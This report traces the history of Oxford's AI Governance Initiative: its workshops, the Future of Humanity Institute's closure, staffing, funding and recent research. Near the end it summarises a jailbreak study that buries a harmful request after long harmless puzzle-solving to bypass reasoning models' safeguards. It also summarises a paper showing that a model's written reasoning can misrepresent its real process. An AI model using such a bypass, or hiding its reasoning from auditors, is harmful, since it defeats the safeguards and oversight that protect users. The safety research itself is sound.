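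Both papers anticipated arguments that continue today. Ziosi was a vice-chair for the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which now expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Companies rely on these evaluators more than before, but still usually give them limited access, technical information and time.

### Two papers from workshops

*AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of these papers to being AIGI's own work, since Ziosi, Dennis, Trager and Bucknall are four of its eight authors. It summarises a small expert workshop on what AI safety institutes should do. The workshop was held under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

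The School dates the memo by Ziosi and colleagues to 12 July 2024, while AIGI's website dates it to 7 December 2024. July is very likely right, because the two dates differ only in having the day and month swapped, and AIGI's website seems to have made the same mistake with its article on the Seoul summit. That article is dated 6 November 2024, but its opening refers back to a busy May, which would make more sense on 11 June.

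Participants suggested that an institute could test models itself, develop standards, or coordinate other organisations' testing, and that a network of institutes could coordinate this work internationally. They also discussed how institutes should work with regulators, whether some should serve a whole region, and how to handle classified material. These choices affect each other. For example, an institute with access to secret intelligence may understand the worst risks better but will find it harder to share what it knows with other countries. Governments launched an international network of institutes in November 2024. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests a narrower focus than some participants had in mind.

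AIGI held the other workshop in July 2024 with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foreign policy think tank. It was about how countries could reach scientific agreement on AI's risks, as they have to some extent on climate change. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) warned that agreement on AI would be harder to reach, because AI's effects are harder to measure and predict, and more entangled with rivalry between states. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) had 24 authors. Its two lead authors, one from each organisation, contributed equally.

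The main choice was between a process run by the UN and one run by independent scientists. A UN process can bring in every government, but it is slow, and governments may fight over the wording. Independent scientists can work faster but have less claim to speak for the world. In *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, Pouget and colleagues recommended both. The UN would build consensus on the broad policy questions, while another organisation would publish more frequent reports on extreme risks and feed them into the UN's work.

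According to Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), the UN created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain, and the panel's 40 researchers released their first assessment on 1 July 2026. The separate International AI Safety Report, which Dennis joined as strategy lead, covers the risks of advanced AI.

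It is hard to say how much of this was due to the paper. The panel grew out of a UN advisory body that had been working since 2023, according to the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). AIGI stayed involved while governments were negotiating the panel's terms in spring 2025. Its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), led by Julia Morse, a political scientist and former visiting fellow at the School, recommended a mandate and working methods for the panel and responded to the first negotiating draft.

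## The initiative's place in Oxford after the Future of Humanity Institute closed

The University of Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, seven months after the School announced AIGI. FHI had been shrinking for years. It had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and after that it could rarely replace people who left. Much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million went unspent. Sandberg records that the Faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. The journalist Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer.

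### Why FHI closed

FHI's researchers mostly blame the Faculty. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and cites a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 a donor offered to pay for expanding FHI's Covid forecasts to the whole world. The university found the money too difficult to accept, partly because FHI would have spent it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

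The university has said much less about the closure. It told Oxford's student newspaper that closing FHI was a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team, according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. It answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement that it regularly reviews how it organises research, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue FHI's work. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

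FHI also had a scandal in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Critics such as the philosopher Émile Torres saw the email as part of a wider problem with FHI's ideas about the long-term future, which Torres called "eugenics on steroids".

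Nearly all the detail about the closure comes from FHI's side, so it is hard to judge how reasonable the Faculty was. But some of FHI's people admit that it was difficult to work with. Sandberg writes that it put too little effort into university politics and misjudged how people would react to its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former colleague, says it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter telling Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research centre in the same Faculty, was still open in November 2024, which suggests that a centre willing to work within the Faculty's rules could survive.

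### Was AIGI a replacement for FHI?

The dates make it unlikely that AIGI was planned as FHI's successor, although both worked on AI at Oxford, the School paid for the start of both, and the university expected other researchers to carry on FHI's work. The School announced AIGI only weeks after the university cleared Bostrom, and before the Faculty announced its decision on the contracts. FHI's senior staff were looking for a way to save it, and discussed joining a college, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. Ough mentions no plan to merge with AIGI or move into the School.

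FHI's appointments went through the Faculty of Philosophy, and Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. AIGI sits directly under the Oxford Martin School, and neither of its directors is a philosopher.

AIGI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) differed most in what they studied. FHI's closing statement lists about 60 key papers, nine of them under AI governance. Others deal with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, infinite ethics, human enhancement, pandemics, and how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. AIGI focused on regulation and institutions and took up almost none of these other subjects. GovAI has a better claim to be the successor to FHI's governance research, since it took the team with it in 2021.

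Work on FHI's other subjects spread across several organisations, and much of the technical work on AI safety moved into companies. Jan Leike, for example, went on to lead alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Cambridge had had its own centre for existential risk since 2012, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its first executive director.

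A few people did move from FHI to AIGI, or at least have connections with both:

| Person | At FHI | At AIGI | There by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Senior researcher | Senior researcher | November 2025, probably 2024 |
| Allan Dafoe | Founded the governance team | Visiting fellow | December 2024 |
| Janvi Ahuja | Doctoral student | Research affiliate | November 2025 |
| Ben Garfinkel | Governance researcher | Postdoctoral researcher | 2026 |

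The most important of these is Ord, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. According to Ough, he was working on AI governance at the School by November 2024. AIGI's newsletter of the following month doesn't mention him, but its November 2025 newsletter calls him a senior researcher. He most likely moved soon after FHI closed. He is also on GovAI's board, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord*, and is a research affiliate of another group, according to Forethought's *Toby Ord*. At a pub gathering to mark FHI's end, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was all right.

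The other links are looser. Dafoe was running frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when the School made him a visiting fellow, so he hadn't come back to Oxford full time. Garfinkel had led GovAI after it left the university, and his title on the initiative's staff page may not reflect how much time he spends there. Ahuja studies infectious diseases, and the initiative still described her as a doctoral student at FHI 19 months after FHI closed.

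### Oxford's other AI centres

AIGI was one of several Oxford groups working on AI and society in 2024. The Institute for Ethics in AI brought philosophers together with people from other humanities subjects, policy and industry, and was closer than AIGI to the philosophical side of FHI. Oxford University's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford Research* describes both groups as working on how to govern AI, so their work overlapped somewhat.

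The Oxford Internet Institute, where Ziosi did her doctorate, studies the internet and digital technology through the social sciences. In 2024 it held a full-day workshop with AIGI on standards for frontier AI. Two of the institute's professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), argue in *AI's existential crisis* that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their own products, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

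Trager also worked at the Blavatnik School of Government, where AI was one policy subject among many. The school has since started a project with the Clooney Foundation for Justice that uses AI to document human rights abuses. Philippa Webb, a professor at the school, also directs the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Webb (2026) argues in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?* that many AI tools never get past the pilot stage and that developers should involve the communities concerned from the start.

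In September 2024 the School added a second AI programme, on threat detection, led by the cybersecurity professor Sadie Creese. It aims to detect when someone has attacked or tampered with an AI system, which no specific method could do at the time, according to Oxford Martin School's *New programmes focus on AI threats, ‘second-life’ EV batteries* (2024). AIGI's technical work is mostly about whether developers are following the rules, so the two programmes complement each other.

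By late 2025 the university had so many AI projects that it appointed Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist, to map and coordinate them. It has also expanded its teaching on AI. Oxford University's *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026) announced a master's degree covering accountability, public benefit and legal responsibility.

### What AIGI had done by December 2024

The most complete record of AIGI's first full year is its own December 2024 newsletter, which it wrote partly to promote itself. By that account, AIGI published nine reports and held eight online workshops for officials, academics, companies and campaigners. They covered AI safety institutes, the future of the AI summits, scientific agreement on risks, and how to monitor AI systems after their release. AIGI also reported its dialogue with technology companies from the United States, Britain and China,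 a gathering of nearly 100 technical researchers, and nearly 100 talks by Trager around the world.

These numbers measure how active AIGI was, but they are weak evidence of whether it changed any decisions. The government posts are better evidence. Besides Ziosi's role in drafting the EU's code, Dennis had joined the UK AI Safety Institute to work on the International AI Safety Report, and Koessler was on secondment to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, where she worked on regulation and risk management.

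Over a year later, Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) cited posts like these as evidence that AIGI was turning research into regulation. They are weak evidence, because an expert can get a government job without the government adopting any of her group's proposals. Dennis and Koessler were also GovAI scholars, so GovAI could claim them just as easily. Ziosi's case is stronger, because she helped write a code that most of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since signed. She was, however, one of several vice-chairs.

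### The Open Philanthropy grant and the doctoral programme

Open Philanthropy's grant of March 2025 gives AIGI about £1.06 million a year for four years. That is more each year than the School's next funding round offered a programme in total. According to Good Ventures, the money is for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics who do technical work useful to governance, so AIGI presumably has to pay for its work on law and diplomacy from other sources.

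The same funder, Open Philanthropy, had been FHI's largest, and FHI's history shows that outside funding doesn't protect a research group inside a university. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy for the institute, and FHI staff told Ough that this was badly received.

AIGI runs the doctoral programme with Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. By March 2025 it had changed its target from seven students a year to between four and eight, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025). Seven started that autumn. FHI had also funded doctoral students, from 2018, but took them from almost every part of the university, including law, medicine and zoology. AIGI's programme is for engineers and computer scientists, and AIGI also wants to teach them about the legal, social and ethical effects of AI.

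Fazl Barez joined in early 2025 to lead AIGI's work on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). He taught AIGI's first course, "AI Safety and Alignment", and supervises doctoral students and postdocs. Two more postdoctoral researchers arrived later that year: Rivka Mitchell, a mathematician who had studied random networks, and Isaac Friend, a computer scientist who had worked on quantum information.

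Barez's arrival moved AIGI closer to the technical safety research that FHI used to do. The initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) describes two of the resulting papers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, one of the two, argues that the reasoning a model writes out before its answer can misrepresent how it reached that answer. An auditor who read only the reasoning could therefore miss a problem.

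*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* tested a way to bypass a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request after a long stretch of harmless puzzle-solving. The attack worked between 94% and 100% of the time on four reasoning models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Earlier work had suggested that more reasoning might make models better at refusing. All four models are now much less capable than the best current models, so the figures don't show how vulnerable those are.

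AIGI also wanted to become a hub for technical governance and planned two conferences a year. In July 2025 it ran a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vancouver, which received 80 papers and accepted 64 as posters. The acceptance rate was high, but the number of submissions suggests that a fair number of researchers now see technical governance as their field.

### AIGI in 2026

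AIGI still has its two founding directors, and Barez is now technical director. Nikki Sun now manages research as well as the programme, and Ziosi leads a group on best practices for AI companies, such as how to manage risks from models they use only internally. AIGI's staff page in 2026 lists about 60 people, but only ten, including the directors, have titles that suggest a staff job. The rest are affiliates, students, visiting fellows and advisers, many of whom work mainly for other organisations.

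AIGI was still hiring in May 2026, when it advertised a two-year job for a researcher on geopolitics, paying £39,424 to £47,779 a year. The researcher would study national security, international institutions and competition between the great powers, according to Oxford University's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Geopolitics* (2026). The advertisement describes AIGI's purpose much as the first ones did in 2023.

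The research now covers more than the five original questions. One new line of work is about how AI might cause parts of the financial system to fail, and whether investors could push companies to manage risks better. Andrew Sutton, a former banker, leads it and is a visiting fellow at AIGI, according to GovAI, where he is also an affiliate. Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher, leads another on what law can teach people trying to make AI systems behave as intended. Ord has written essays on whether AI companies can keep improving their models by using more compute. He concluded in 2025 that gains from the latest method, reinforcement learning, might soon level off, though models have improved a great deal since.

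AIGI has also taken up a subject close to Osborne's earlier work on jobs. In October 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a paper, led by AIGI, on "agentic inequality", meaning the gaps that could open between people with good AI agents and people with poor ones or none. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on someone's behalf, such as negotiating a price. The paper separates three kinds of gap:

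- **Availability:** whether a person can use an agent at all.
- **Quality:** how well the agent reasons, how reliable it is, and which other systems it can use.
- **Quantity:** how many agents a person can afford to run at once.

The paper cites an experiment in which a Stanford-led team had agents bargain over real products. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit, according to Oxford Martin School's *AI agents could give everyone a lawyer, an accountant and a negotiator*. The paper also argues that cheap, widely available agents could narrow existing gaps by giving more people the kind of help that now requires a lawyer or accountant. Matthew Sharp, who led the research, was an outside affiliate in 2025 and is now on AIGI's staff.

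AIGI continues its core work on frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out unresolved problems in risk management, as AIGI's 2024 paper had done for technical governance. It has 29 authors, including Trager. AIGI researchers also told MPs in 2026 that Britain could not count on continued access to the most advanced AI systems, which foreign companies mostly control.

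### Ties to AI companies

AIGI works closely with some of the companies whose regulation it studies. Dafoe and Joslyn Barnhart were at Google DeepMind when they became visiting fellows. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent people to AIGI's workshops in Geneva in 2025, and they and Microsoft took part in a two-day meeting in Oxford on how to test the reliability of AI agents.

These ties are useful because companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, but they may also lead researchers to go easy on people they work with or hope to work for. In its work on who should develop AI evaluations, AIGI identifies conflicts of interest as a similar problem when companies assess their own models. AIGI's only known large grant came from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder rather than an AI company, but depending on a single donor has its own risks. Open Philanthropy also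 funded FHI and GovAI, so its priorities have had a lot of influence on what Oxford researchers in this field study.

AIGI's leaders criticise AI companies in public. In September 2026, Osborne and Barez argued in *Flying blind into the AI age* that existing tests can't show whether AI is slipping out of human control. They want better measurement tools, partly to rein in the companies that own the technology.
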